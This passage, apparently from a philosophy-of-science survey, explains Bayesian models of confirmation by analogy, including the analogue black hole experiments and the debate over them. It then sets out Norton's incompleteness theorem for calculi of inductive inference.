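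P(T | E) = P(T | X) × P(X | E) + P(T | not-X) × P(not-X | E)

P(T) = P(T | X) × P(X) + P(T | not-X) × P(not-X)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and using the fact that the probabilities of X and not-X add up to 1, gives

P(T | E) − P(T) = [P(X | E) − P(X)] × [P(T | X) − P(T | not-X)]

The first bracket is how much the experiment changes the probability of the shared factor. The second is how much difference the shared factor makes to the probability of the claim about people. E confirms T if both are positive and has no effect on the probability of T if either is zero. The formula also gives the result about old evidence, since the first bracket is zero for anyone already certain of E.

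Suppose, using invented numbers, that P(X) is 0.3. The rats recover with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false, and people recover with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. The probability of E is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, so the experiment raises the probability of X from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The probability of T rises from 0.31 to about 0.56. If the rats had not recovered, it would have fallen to about 0.14.

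Someone who starts with P(X) at 0.03 but agrees about everything else raises P(T) from 0.12 to 0.19. Both people count the rat study as confirmation, but only the one who reaches 0.56 thinks the compound will probably work. If the study is already known, nobody can use it to raise P(T) again, but a researcher can still work out what probability it supports and use that value, 0.56 or 0.19, as the prior for the next study.

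The derivation would fail if, for example, X were the claim that the compound works in both species. If X were false and the compound worked in rats, it could not work in people, so the result in rats would still carry information about people even if we knew whether X was true. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter conclude that X has to cover every relevant feature that source and target share. With two such features, X needs four values, one for each combination. They add that the science concerned has to identify these features empirically.

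They also worry that the model makes confirmation too easy. The Big Bang is a common cause of everything that has happened since, so evidence about any system might slightly confirm a hypothesis about almost any other. But the product of the two brackets in the formula is far too small for this to matter. Physicists are nearly certain of the Big Bang, so the first bracket is close to zero, and the Big Bang makes almost no difference to whether a particular drug works, so the second is too.

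Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. One compound has cured 80 per cent of human patients. Another has cured 95 per cent of rats, and physicians calculate from this that it should cure 80 per cent of people. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter expect nearly every patient to choose the compound tested on people, and suggest that we hesitate to accept results from rats as evidence about human recovery at all. Another explanation is that the patients do not believe the physicians' estimate. That estimate depends on the physicians' probabilities for X and for what follows from X, and a patient who suspects that those are too high should expect a lower cure rate from the second compound.

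### Black holes and flowing fluids

Philosophers have debated this model mostly in connection with black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should give off faint thermal radiation, but no one has detected it. Larger black holes should give off colder radiation, and for the black holes astronomers can find, it would be millions of times colder than the cosmic microwave background.

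In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a fluid can also have a horizon. If the fluid flows inwards faster than sound travels through it, sound cannot escape, just as light cannot escape a black hole. Physicists call such systems dumb holes. The equations for sound in a suitable fluid have the same form as those Hawking used for light near a black hole, and they predict thermal emission of sound. Experimenters have since looked for the effect in water tanks, light pulses and Bose-Einstein condensates, which are gases so cold that their atoms behave collectively. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported it in a condensate, where, unlike at a black hole, an observer can make measurements on both sides of the horizon.

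The likeness extends to a weak point in Hawking's calculation. The radiation's wavelength, traced back towards the horizon, shrinks far below the smallest scale at which physicists trust their theories of space and time. In the fluid, the sound's wavelength shrinks below the distance between atoms, where the equations for a continuous fluid no longer hold. An experiment can show whether the fluid still emits the sound when those equations fail.

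Dardashti and colleagues use the following four claims:

- X: physics at ultra-high frequencies does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum, in any of these systems.
- M: Hawking's modelling framework is adequate for black holes.
- A: the corresponding framework is adequate for the laboratory system.
- E: the experimenters observe the predicted effect in the laboratory.

X bears on both M and A, and A bears on E. They prove that E confirms M if P(X) lies strictly between 0 and 1, X makes M and A more probable, and A makes E more probable. The increase is

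P(M | E) − P(M) = [P(X) × P(not-X) / P(E)] × [P(A | X) − P(A | not-X)] × [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)] × [P(M | X) − P(M | not-X)]

This is the shared-factor formula with M as the claim about the target and one extra link, since the product of the first three brackets is P(X | E) − P(X). Identical equations alone are not enough for confirmation. Without X, the two frameworks would be probabilistically independent, and the laboratory result would not change the probability of M.

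The proof of confirmation does not need X to have a high prior probability, but the size of the increase depends on that prior. Dardashti and colleagues set it above one half because Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that a wide range of unknown effects at short wavelengths would leave the radiation almost unchanged. But Unruh and Schützhold proved this only for systems that meet certain conditions, and they called it an open question whether black holes meet them. Nappo and Cangiotti therefore see no basis for such a high prior.

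More experiments reduce the importance of the prior. Suppose that physicists observe the effect in several different media, that the results are independent of one another given X and given not-X, and that the other numbers are the same as in the rat example. The table shows the probability of T.

| Different sources showing the effect | P(T) if P(X) starts at 0.3 | P(T) if P(X) starts at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
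| 0 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Neither column can exceed 0.8, the probability of T if X is certain. Dardashti and colleagues prove that such a ceiling always exists. In their own example, a person who gives X a prior above one half gets nearly all the available confirmation from three or four successful experiments. Karim Thébault, one of the four authors, had thought in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) that a variety of experiments might provide conclusive support.

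They also prove that, if P(X) is above one half, physicists learn more about black holes from an experiment when they were less sure beforehand that the model of the medium was adequate. For this reason they recommend superfluid helium-3 over condensates. Nappo and Cangiotti reject the advice, because experimenters who do not understand a medium cannot tell whether they have produced an analogue of Hawking radiation or something else. Both points can be true, because the theorem compares media that are alike in other respects, but E is also a less reliable sign of A in a poorly understood medium, which reduces the confirmation.

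### Hesse's requirements as inequalities

Nappo and Cangiotti think this type of reasoning is ordinary, and that physicists learn from dumb holes in the way pharmacologists learn from mice. They start from three requirements that Hesse placed on arguments by analogy in a 1963 book. These are separate from her three conditions on systems of inductive logic. First, people must be able to recognise the similarities between the source and the target without the argument. Second, it must be a serious possibility that the connection between the properties of the source also holds in the target. Third, no known difference between the two may directly undermine the conclusion.

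With T as the claim that actual black holes radiate, and E and X much as before, they translate the requirements as follows:

- C1: P(T) and P(E) are both strictly between 0 and 1.
- C2: P(X) is strictly between 0 and 1, P(T | X) is greater than P(T), and E does not lower the probability of T, either given X or given not-X.
- C3: P(E | X) is greater than P(E | not-X).

These conditions imply that P(T | E) is greater than P(T), by a theorem that William Roche and Tomoji Shogenji published in 2013. The shared-factor formula shows why, since C2 and C3 make both of its brackets positive. The formula assumes that E makes no difference to T once the truth about X is known, but C2 also allows E to support T in some further way, so the increase is at least as large as the formula gives. Nappo (2022) had already argued in *Confirmation by analogy* that Hesse's criteria agree closely with the Bayesian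 idea of confirmation.

The match is rough, as Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge. Any two claims that are neither certain nor impossible satisfy C1, however artificial the likeness between them, unless the person has already given artificial claims a probability of zero. C3 stands for the absence of a critical difference, but it compares the probability of the laboratory result with and without X, and it can hold even if black holes differ from fluids in some way that matters. A known difference of that kind would have to show up as a low P(X) or a small gap between P(T | X) and P(T | not-X). Someone therefore has to judge whether Hesse's requirements are met before using the inequalities to work out what follows.

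For dumb holes, the judgement depends on physics. To support relevance, Nappo and Cangiotti point out that both derivations of the radiation use equations known to fail at short wavelengths, and that this failure did not affect the emission of sound in Unruh's numerical work on fluids. To support the third requirement, they cite Unruh's remark that it is "hard to imagine" what could make gravity behave differently. That is a weak reason, since nobody has a tested theory of gravity at the relevant scale.

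### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, deny that the laboratory results confirm anything about black holes. On their view, experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything accurately described by quantum field theory in curved spacetime, the framework Hawking used, will radiate. Concluding that actual black holes radiate requires the further assumption that the framework describes black holes, and physicists wanted to detect Hawking radiation partly to find out whether it does.

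They accept that the Bayesian version assumes less, because it gives only some probability to the claim that black holes belong with the other systems. But they object to connecting X with M. Once a Bayesian connects them, a physicist can become more and more confident about black holes by working in the laboratory, "without ever looking at a black hole".

Crowther and colleagues illustrate this with consciousness. A functionalist, who thinks that any system with the right functional organisation is conscious, gives that thesis a probability of 0.75, and a dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious human beings. According to Crowther and colleagues, each observation raises the probability that a different system with the same organisation, such as the population of China as a whole, is conscious. The dualist rightly objects that observing people has no bearing on the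 question.

The shared-factor formula supports the dualist here. A dualist expects human beings to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so P(E | X) equals P(E | not-X), the first bracket is zero and the probability of the target claim stays the same. The example therefore does not show that the model makes confirmation too easy, but users of the model do have to ask whether the laboratory result was to be expected anyway. If physicists had good independent reasons to think that sound in fluids would behave as predicted, whatever happens in other systems, P(E | not-X) would be high. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.2 in the earlier example, the probability of T would rise only from 0.31 to 0.32. Dardashti and colleagues make the same point, and argue that there were no such reasons because the problem of short wavelengths affects every type of source.

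Nappo and Cangiotti reply to the charge of circularity with the example of Galileo. He had no independent proof that light behaves near the Moon as it does on the Earth, and his opponents thought that the heavens were different. He assumed the point in dispute, yet the moving patterns of light still gave some support to the claim that there are mountains on the Moon. They say that inductive reasoning may rely on an assumption that is only a serious possibility. They add that black holes are no less accessible than the Moon was to Galileo, since photographs of them exist. This does not help much, because the photographs do not test Hawking's framework under the conditions that matter, whereas Galileo's telescope showed him the patterns he was explaining.

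The model can represent a sceptic's doubt about the connection. Suppose a physicist thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that X has any bearing on black holes, and that otherwise T has a probability of 0.31 whether X is true or not. Then P(T | X) is 0.36 and P(T | not-X) is 0.29, and the experiment raises the probability of T from 0.31 to 0.34. Further experiments on fluids can never raise it above 0.36, because they provide no evidence about whether X bears on black holes. The experiments would fail to confirm T only if the physicist were certain that X has no bearing on black holes, which Crowther and colleagues do not argue. But they are right that the experiments cannot establish the connection, and a physicist who gives it a small probability learns very little about T from them.

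Crowther and colleagues write that analogue experiments confirm no more and no less than other analogies do. Nappo and Cangiotti agree, but they think that ordinary analogies can confirm.

### Targets that nobody can observe

Bartha uses an example with two boxes to show why a small P(X) does not make the assumption modest. Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads into each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails into each. They take the first box away, then toss the coin from the second box, and it lands heads.

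This confirms that the coin in the missing box favours heads. If the hidden toss was fair and the biased coins land on their favoured side 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the hidden toss had only a 0.01 chance of heads, the probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. It rises for any starting value between 0 and 1, because the procedure guarantees that the two boxes hold coins of the same kind. If two people had filled the boxes without consulting each other, tossing one coin would give no information about the other. Similarly, *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* identifies the real assumption about black holes as the structure that makes M and A depend on the same X, and giving X a low prior does not weaken that assumption.

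In Bartha's strong cases, a well-tested generalisation takes the place of the two-box procedure. The Victorian engineer William Froude found that a model and a ship are comparable when both have the same ratio of speed to the square root of length times gravitational acceleration. The resistance caused by waves and eddies is then proportional to the cube of the length. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship must travel at a fifth of its speed, and the ship will meet 15,625 times as much of this resistance. Engineers had tested ships as well as models, so they knew they could rely on the rule.

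In medicine the connection is less complete, but researchers can develop it. Spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills motor neurons, results from defects in a gene for which people also have up to four copies of an imperfect backup. Mice have no backup. A mouse with one working copy of its gene is healthy, and a mouse with none dies before birth, so mice never get the disease naturally. Researchers therefore delete one copy in mice and alter the other to resemble the human backup. These mice develop the disease, and studies of them have helped produce treatments for people. Bartha counts this as a good candidate for incremental confirmation because the researchers started from the broad fact that mice and people share a genetic inheritance, then made it more specific by studying both.

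Nobody can study black holes the way they can study the source system. Bartha thinks that when the target is out of reach, Norton's advice to investigate the facts of both domains cannot settle whether an analogy confirms, and that this is a reason to reconsider formal models. But the link between X and M in Dardashti and colleagues' model then needs a justification, which has to come from general theory or from whatever physicists can observe of black holes. A further question is whether a prior for X would itself express a local fact in Norton's sense.

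An inaccessible target does not by itself rule out confirmation. To learn how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core, physicists squeezed samples between diamonds and heated them to the pressure and temperature of a planet's core. Dardashti and colleagues use this case to show that ordinary experiments also need an argument that the sample represents the target. No one has measured iron in the core directly, but there is plenty of independent evidence about iron in general. For black holes, the two sides disagree about the corresponding evidence for Hawking's framework.

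### Work from 2025 and 2026

Physicists still disagree in the same way. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) treats the predicted thermal emission in analogue systems as corroborating Hawking radiation from real black holes. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) rests the case for the radiation mainly on theory and calls direct verification "quite impossible" for now. There are at least four derivations of the radiation besides Hawking's own, as *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) describes. The philosopher David Wallace takes them together as strong support, while Erik Curiel replies that some of them rely on assumptions that contradict those of others. If Curiel is right, the derivations are less useful as independent grounds for a high P(X) or for a link between X and black holes.

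In an optical analogue of a black hole, Procopio and colleagues found a single, direct process that explains both the radiation and its effect back on the system that produces it, as ScienceAlert reports. Physicists had previously attributed the radiation in such systems to a complicated chain of optical interactions. In the paper, published in *Nature* on 1 July 2026 according to the science writer Ryan Whalen, Procopio and colleagues write that "maybe" astrophysical black holes radiate by a similarly simple process. Their explanation requires a particular form of interaction between the radiation and the optical equivalent of the gravitational field. For an inference to black holes, the shared factor would have to include that interaction, and the experiment cannot show that gravity has it. The result therefore makes an idea about black holes plausible, in Bartha's sense, but does not confirm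 it.

Procopio and colleagues stimulated the radiation rather than waiting for it to arise spontaneously. *A decade-long journey to stimulate Hawking radiation with a single photon* describes how another group did the same, measuring radiation that a single photon had set off in an optical fibre. Because black holes would radiate spontaneously, Crowther and colleagues consider the analogy with stimulated radiation weaker than the analogy with spontaneous radiation. Nappo and Cangiotti reply by citing Unruh's result that the classical behaviour of any linear amplifier completely determines its quantum noise. If black holes and dumb holes are both linear amplifiers, a classical test is also evidence about the quantum effect, unless quantum field theory is too rough an approximation for gravity.

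*Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) distinguishes cosmology from black holes. Laboratory condensates can also imitate an expanding universe, and the paper argues that these results do carry over, because observers have tested quantum field theory in curved spacetime well in cosmology. Only particular cosmological situations are out of reach, not the whole system. Crowther and colleagues had assessed the same evidence less favourably. The main test is the pattern of density variations in the early universe. It supports the framework only if cosmic inflation or something like it took place, and at least one rival theory predicts the same pattern without using the framework.

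## What does Norton's incompleteness theorem prove, and how?

*A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2019) proves that, on certain assumptions, no calculus of inductive inference can do without outside input and still be useful. In the examples of the rats and the black holes, that input was a probability that someone had to choose for the shared factor. A Bayesian could try to calculate this probability from other evidence, but the larger calculation would need starting numbers of its own. The theorem implies that, on the same assumptions, enlarging the calculation further cannot remove this need without making the calculus useless. The proof uses only elementary logic and counting.

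### What a complete calculus would be

A calculus of induction consists of explicit rules for computing how strongly one proposition supports another. Norton calls a calculus complete if its rules alone settle every question of support within some domain, which could be as large as all of science. With a complete calculus for science, one could find out whether evidence favours simple hypotheses by proving a theorem, just as one can prove that there are infinitely many primes.

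Norton (2015), in *The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, uses simplicity to show how ordinary calculations fall short of completeness. Suppose there are ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones, and that one of each kind fits the data equally well. If each group has a prior of 1/2, split equally among its members, each simple hypothesis has a prior of 0.05 and each complicated one 0.005, so the simple hypothesis that fits ends up ten times as probable as the complicated one. If all 110 hypotheses have the same prior, the two end up equally probable. The rules of probability permit both choices. The decision to divide the probability between the groups is an example of external inductive content, the judgements of support that a calculus needs but cannot supply.

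Norton compares the theorem with Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, but he calls Gödel's result profound and his own "rather banal".

### Support that depends only on deduction

[A | B] is the strength of the support that B gives to A, which need not be a probability. Norton assumes only that some strengths are greater than others, that whenever one strength is greater than another there is a third between them, and that there is a greatest strength and a least. A proposition supports itself with the greatest strength and supports anything it contradicts with the least.

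The rules of a complete calculus may not use judgements of support from outside the domain. Norton argues that this leaves only the deductive relations among the propositions, such as entailment and incompatibility. He therefore represents completeness by the requirement that these relations alone fix every strength of support. He calls a calculus that meets this requirement deductively definable.

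An explicit definition gives a formula. In simple hypothetico-deductive confirmation, for example, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis entails the evidence. An implicit definition gives a list of conditions that only one assignment of strengths satisfies. The list can include the usual axioms of probability, which say that no probability is negative, that a proposition that must be true has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. Apart from the probabilities themselves, these axioms mention only deductive relations. But infinitely many assignments satisfy them, so the definition needs a further condition, for example that the most specific possibilities are equally probable.

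A rule that made the second possibility twice as probable as the first, and the third three times as probable as the first, would not qualify, because the deductive relations don't determine which possibility is first.

### Atoms and the symmetry theorem

The most specific possibilities are the atoms, which are consistent propositions that no other consistent proposition entails. If every combination of truth values for A and B is possible, they generate four atoms: A and B, A and not-B, not-A and B, and not-A and not-B. Every other consistent proposition is equivalent to two or more atoms joined by "or". The propositions form a Boolean algebra, in which one proposition entails another exactly when all the atoms of the first are also atoms of the second.

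The names of the atoms therefore make no difference, since exchanging two of them throughout the algebra leaves the pattern of entailments the same. In one of Norton's examples, the police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. They then learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh. Boston and New York are two of the three atoms that remain, so if only deductive relations count, the evidence must support them equally. The police may know that New York has far more places to hide, but this knowledge is not part of the deductive relations among the four propositions.

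The symmetry theorem generalises the point. Write #P for the number of atoms in P. In the simplest case, [A | B] depends only on how A and B are related to each other and to the atoms. Then there is some function f such that

[A | B] = f( #(A & B), #(A & not-B), #(not-A & B), #(not-A & not-B) )

To prove it, suppose that another pair of propositions, C and D, has the same four counts. We can then pair off the atoms of A & B with those of C & D, and do the same for the other three groups. Each atom belongs to exactly one of the four groups, so the pairing relabels the whole algebra. It turns A into C and B into D and preserves all deductive relations. A deductively definable calculus must therefore give [A | B] the same value as [C | D], so the counts determine the strength.

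Each choice of f defines a different calculus. The classical definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones, is #(A & B) / #B. Norton (2010), in *Deductively Definable Logics of Induction*, also describes a non-probabilistic calculus, which multiplies this ratio by #(A & B) / #A. The extra factor lowers the support for a proposition that includes possibilities the evidence has ruled out. For the art thief, the classical definition gives "Boston" and "Boston or Pittsburgh" the same support, 1/3, while the other calculus gives them 1/3 and 1/6.

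In the full theorem, a strength may also depend on how A and B relate to other propositions. Suppose there is a fixed list of m propositions, perhaps every proposition that scientists have ever considered. Each atom makes each proposition on the list true or false, so the atoms fall into 2^m groups, some of which may be empty. The function f then has 2^m arguments instead of four, and the proof by pairing off atoms is the same.

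### Splitting atoms

One can always refine a list of atoms by replacing an atom with several more specific ones that together are equivalent to it. This is called a disjunctive refinement. For example, the police might replace "the thief is in Boston" with a list of hiding places in Boston. The original propositions keep their meaning, but the numbers of atoms in them change, so the strengths of support may change too.

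Refining a description should sometimes change what we infer. Norton, in *What Logics of Induction are There?*, imagines that the sun has risen on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which seems good evidence that it will rise on Friday. A finer description adds that it was up for 40 minutes on Monday, then 30, then 20, then 10. The observer is probably in the Arctic at the start of winter and should not expect a sunrise on Friday. Other refinements are irrelevant. Dividing the proposition that a candidate will win an election into cases by the number of bats nesting in a belfry should not affect anyone's forecast.

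Norton therefore requires asymptotic stability, which means that further refinement must eventually make almost no difference to the strengths of support. For each pair of propositions on the fixed list, the strength of support must approach a limit. For any interval around that limit, however narrow, there must be some refinement after which the strength stays inside the interval, whatever further refinements follow.

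The paper illustrates convergence with a dart that lands at random on a square board. The probability that it lands inside the largest circle that fits on the board is π/4, or about 0.785. If eight of ten equally probable atoms represent the inside of the circle, the approximation is 0.8. If 79 of a hundred do, it is 0.79, and finer divisions come as close to π/4 as one likes.

Strictly, this is not a refinement as Norton defines it. Splitting each of the ten atoms into ten would put 80 of the 100 new atoms inside the circle, leaving the ratio at 0.8. The example reaches 0.79 only by choosing again which atoms represent the circle. A proper refinement could start from a grid of small squares and cut every square that the circle crosses into two atoms, one inside and one outside. As the grid becomes finer, the crossed squares make up a negligible share of the total, and the proportion of atoms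 inside the circle tends to π/4. Both versions converge to π/4 only because nearly all their atoms have equal areas. Dividing the inside of the circle much more finely than the outside could bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

### Malicious refinements

Suppose the evidence is "a1 or a2", where a1 and a2 are atoms. By the symmetry theorem, the evidence supports both equally, and the classical definition gives each 1/2. Now split a1 into 99 atoms. The evidence now contains 100 atoms, 99 from a1 and one from a2, so the classical definition gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If we split a2 into 99 atoms instead, the values are reversed, even though the evidence and the two hypotheses are the same throughout.

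Norton calls such refinements malicious, and they can do the same damage at any stage. If a1 already has 99 atoms, splitting a2 into 9,801 brings the support for a1 down to 0.01. In *No Place to Stand*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2021), the art thief has an accomplice at police headquarters. The accomplice lists 1,000 hiding places in Boston and ten in each of the other two ports, which gives Boston a probability of 0.98, and could just as easily have sent the police to New York. Making all the refinements before calculating anything would not help, because there is always another one to make.

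This is a more general form of an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule of spreading credence evenly. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name in 1921 and showed how it leads to contradictions. Norton retells one of Keynes's examples with the place names changed. All we know about a person is that they come from Australasia. Either they are a New Zealander or they are not, so each possibility gets 1/2. But a New Zealander comes from either the North Island or the South Island. That makes three possibilities, each of which gets 1/3, so the probability that the person is a New Zealander is now 2/3. The same lack of information has led to two different probabilities for the same claim, and the principle contains nothing that would tell us which list of possibilities to use. (Norton accepts the principle as a truism about evidence and blames the use of probabilities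 to express it.)

The theorem extends Keynes's problem from prior probabilities to every strength of support, and to every calculus that computes those strengths from deductive relations.

### The general proof

The classical definition is unstable, and the theorem shows that no other function f does better. If a calculus is deductively definable, asymptotically stable and continuous, in a sense explained below, then all the strengths of support among the listed propositions tend to the same limit. These include the greatest and the least strength, so in the limit a proposition supports itself no more strongly than it supports its own denial. Norton calls such a calculus trivial.

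The proof first sorts strengths into classes. Two propositions, which divide the atoms into four groups, are enough to show how it works, since more propositions only add groups. An empty group corresponds to a deductive relation. For example, if A & not-B has no atoms, then A entails B. Two strengths belong to the same class if the same groups are empty for both. Splitting atoms can enlarge a group that already has some but cannot fill an empty one, so a strength never leaves its class.

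Take an algebra with ten atoms. Suppose that the four counts for A and B are 2, 3, 4 and 1, and that those for C and D are 1, 1, 2 and 6. No group is empty for either pair, so [A | B] and [C | D] are in the same class. Now refine the algebra in two separate ways:

- In one refinement, split atoms until the counts for A and B are 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- In the other, start again from the original ten atoms and split them until the counts for C and D are 2, 3, 4 and 6.

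By the symmetry theorem, [A | B] in the first refined algebra equals [C | D] in the second. Whenever we split atoms in the first algebra, we can split atoms in the second so that the counts still match. The two strengths stay equal at every step, so they approach the same limit. By asymptotic stability, the limit of each strength doesn't depend on which refinements we use, so [A | B] and [C | D] have the same limit however we refine the algebra. The argument works for any two strengths in the same class, because we can always raise the smaller counts to match the larger ones.

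The limit could still differ from class to class, but the continuity condition rules this out. It requires, roughly, that the number of atoms in any one group makes less and less difference as the other non-empty groups grow. The classical definition meets this condition. For example, if not-A & B contains a million atoms, then [A | B] is about one in a million when A & B contains a single atom, and zero when it contains none.

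Suppose two classes differ only in that one group has atoms in the first class and is empty in the second. In the first class, we refine the algebra until the strength is very close to its limit and will stay there. Say the group has 50 atoms by then. We leave those 50 alone and keep splitting atoms in the other non-empty groups, so the strength stays close to its limit. In the second class, we give the other groups the same large numbers of atoms, which brings the strength close to that class's limit. By continuity, the difference between 50 atoms and none becomes negligible as the other groups grow, so the two strengths come as close together as we like. The two limits must therefore be the same.

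We can get from any class to any other by emptying or filling one group at a time. If A and B are compatible and neither entails the other, emptying A & not-B makes A entail B. Emptying not-A & B as well makes the two propositions equivalent, which gives [A | B] its greatest strength. Emptying only A & B instead makes them contradict each other, which gives [A | B] its least strength. Each step leaves the limit unchanged, so all the classes have the same limit.

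### The earlier version and the continuity condition

The 2010 paper contained a version of the theorem without the continuity condition. Its proof uses what Norton calls a clone refinement. Suppose that a series of refinements favours A over an incompatible proposition B. If we exchange the roles of A and B, the same series favours B over A. So if the limits do not depend on the refinements, neither proposition can be favoured. Norton concluded that all propositions that are neither necessarily true nor contradictory have the same limiting support on the background alone, and that evidence confirms equally all such hypotheses that entail it.

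In 2019 Norton wrote that he had failed in the 2010 version to recognise the need for a continuity condition. If a strength depends only on the two propositions and the atoms, the 2010 comparisons are all between strengths in the same class, and the clone argument is enough for those. But the clone argument does not connect one class with another, and the 2019 paper has many more classes because it also allows a strength to depend on other listed propositions.

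The continuity condition excludes some calculi that have more than one strength. For example, let [A | B] be 1 if B entails A, 0 if B contradicts A, and 1/2 in every other case. This calculus is deductively definable, and it is stable under every refinement because splitting atoms never changes what entails what. It has three strengths, but it is not continuous, because a single atom can determine whether B entails A, however many atoms the other groups contain.

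Norton replies that a calculus with one limit for each class is still trivial. This is true of the example, which treats all evidence short of proof alike, but less clearly true when the list of propositions is long. One possible rule gives the least strength to any hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, and scores every other hypothesis by how many of the listed consequences of the evidence it also entails. The rule uses only deductive relations, and no refinement would change a score. It would be a poor guide, because adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis leaves its score unchanged. But it is not trivial, and only the continuity condition excludes it. The paper's case for that condition is that typical functions satisfy it, including any that depend only on ratios of atom counts. Someone who gives special weight to exact entailment has a reason to reject the condition.

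### Is it fair to require stability under every refinement?

Norton defends asymptotic stability by arguing that the same propositions belong to many different algebras, and that without some agreement among these algebras, support would have no definite strength. Requiring all of them to agree would be too strong, so he requires agreement only in the long run.

The examples of the sunrise, the dartboard and the hiding places support only a weaker requirement, that strengths should settle down as one adds relevant distinctions. The theorem requires them to settle down under every possible refinement, including those chosen to mislead. A calculus that counts atoms cannot meet this requirement, while ordinary probability often meets it easily. In Norton's example, the outcome "one" of a die roll is split according to whether the die lands on the left or the right of the table. Anyone who knows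 how dice behave, and thinks the two sides equally likely, gives each new possibility a probability of 1/12, so the probability of a one is still 1/6. Counting the seven atoms would make it 2/7. The ordinary treatment is stable because it relies on what people know about dice, which is also why it is not deductively definable.

To adopt the weaker requirement, a defender of completeness would have to distinguish relevant refinements, such as the length of the day, from irrelevant ones, such as the number of bats. That distinction is a judgement about what is evidence for what, so a complete calculus would have to derive it. The strict requirement is therefore fair to someone who claims that a calculus can be complete. It has much less force against people who don't claim this and are willing to say which refinements they consider relevant.

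One could also give up stability and say that evidence supports a claim only relative to a particular list of possibilities. This is consistent, but the probability that the thief is in Boston then depends on the list, and the police still have to decide which list to use.

### What the calculus needs from outside

The theorem applies to more than probability, since f can be any function of the atom counts that meets the conditions. The strict proof covers finite algebras of propositions and strengths of support between two propositions. Norton argues that the same reasoning extends to infinite algebras, to logics that analyse propositions into subjects and predicates, and to measures of support that include background knowledge as a third term. His reason is that these logics also have many symmetries and allow refinement. The paper sketches these extensions but doesn't prove them.

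The theorem shows that any useful application of a calculus that meets the theorem's other conditions must include some external inductive content. It gives no reason to stop using probability in a particular domain, and Norton says its local importance is small.

For a die, the external content may be the judgement that the six faces are equally probable, while the finer possibilities that come from splitting them need not be. Ray Solomonoff proposed priors that favour hypotheses a short computer program can generate. According to Norton, the external content here is the assumption that the world is such that these hypotheses deserve to be favoured.

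The Johnson-Carnap rule contains external content too. Suppose a bag holds balls of three colours, and let the atoms be the 27 complete records of three draws. If the atoms are all equally probable, the probability that the third ball is red is 1/3 whatever the first two were, so nobody can learn from the draws. With every α equal to 1, the rule gives the record red, red, red a probability of 1/10 and the record red, blue, green a probability of 1/60. The rule makes learning from experience possible because it favours uniform records, and that preference does not come from counting the atoms.

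External content can have good support, possibly from another calculation. Norton points out that merging the two calculations would not produce a complete one, because the theorem would apply to the merged calculation as well. If they remain separate, a rule from outside both is needed to carry results from one to the other. One such rule is the philosopher David Lewis's principal principle, which tells people to match the strength of support for an outcome to its known physical chance.

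Norton takes the theorem to favour the material theory, but the proof does not depend on what the external content is. A personal opinion or a convention about which possibilities to treat as equal would break the symmetry just as well as a fact would, so the claim that facts supply this content needs other arguments.

The theorem also applies to facts added to the algebra as further propositions. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Norton concedes that the algebra may include a fact that licenses an inference, but that a non-trivial calculus would then still need some inductive notion from outside. So adding the proposition that the moving patches on the Moon are likely to be shadows does not determine how likely they are to be shadows. In a deductively definable calculus, that proposition is another collection of atoms, and the word "likely" does not affect how many atoms it contains.

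## Does the theorem matter to Bayesians who do not claim completeness?

The theorem rules out any useful calculus that needs no outside judgements of support. Some Bayesians might look for a calculus to which it does not apply. Others never expected the rules of probability to supply everything, so they can accept the theorem without changing how they work. Norton answers both groups, but his answer to the first is stronger.

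### Richer logics and preferred languages

The strict proof uses propositional logic, which treats "platinum conducts" as a single unit. Norton argues that the atoms remain symmetric in predicate logic, even though it separates the thing from the property. He adds that refinement is still possible, because one can replace a property with a list of narrower ones. As Norton notes, Michael Titelbaum had already argued from a symmetry among predicates that no purely syntactic relation can make evidence favour one hypothesis over another.

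Infinite algebras only add a complication. No ordinary probability distribution can give every atom in an infinite list the same probability, because the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero. One could give up countable additivity, but the symmetry would remain.

One could also change what the calculus measures. A three-place measure gives the support for H from E against a background B. If one calculates it from the two-place strengths [H | E & B] and [H | B], the theorem carries over automatically, because both strengths tend to the same limit. A four-place measure compares the support for two hypotheses, and Norton expects the proof to work for it with little change.

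Bayesians also have measures of confirmation, which are meant to separate the effect of the evidence from the prior. One common measure is the posterior minus the prior. Three astronomers who saw the points of light on the Moon, and agreed about the likelihoods, started with priors of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5. Their differences are 0.45, 0.22 and 0.38, so this measure still depends on the prior. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is 7 for all three. Norton calls it the best candidate for a measure that does not depend on priors, but cites work by Greg Gandenberger, who found that it has difficulties much like those of the principle of indifference.

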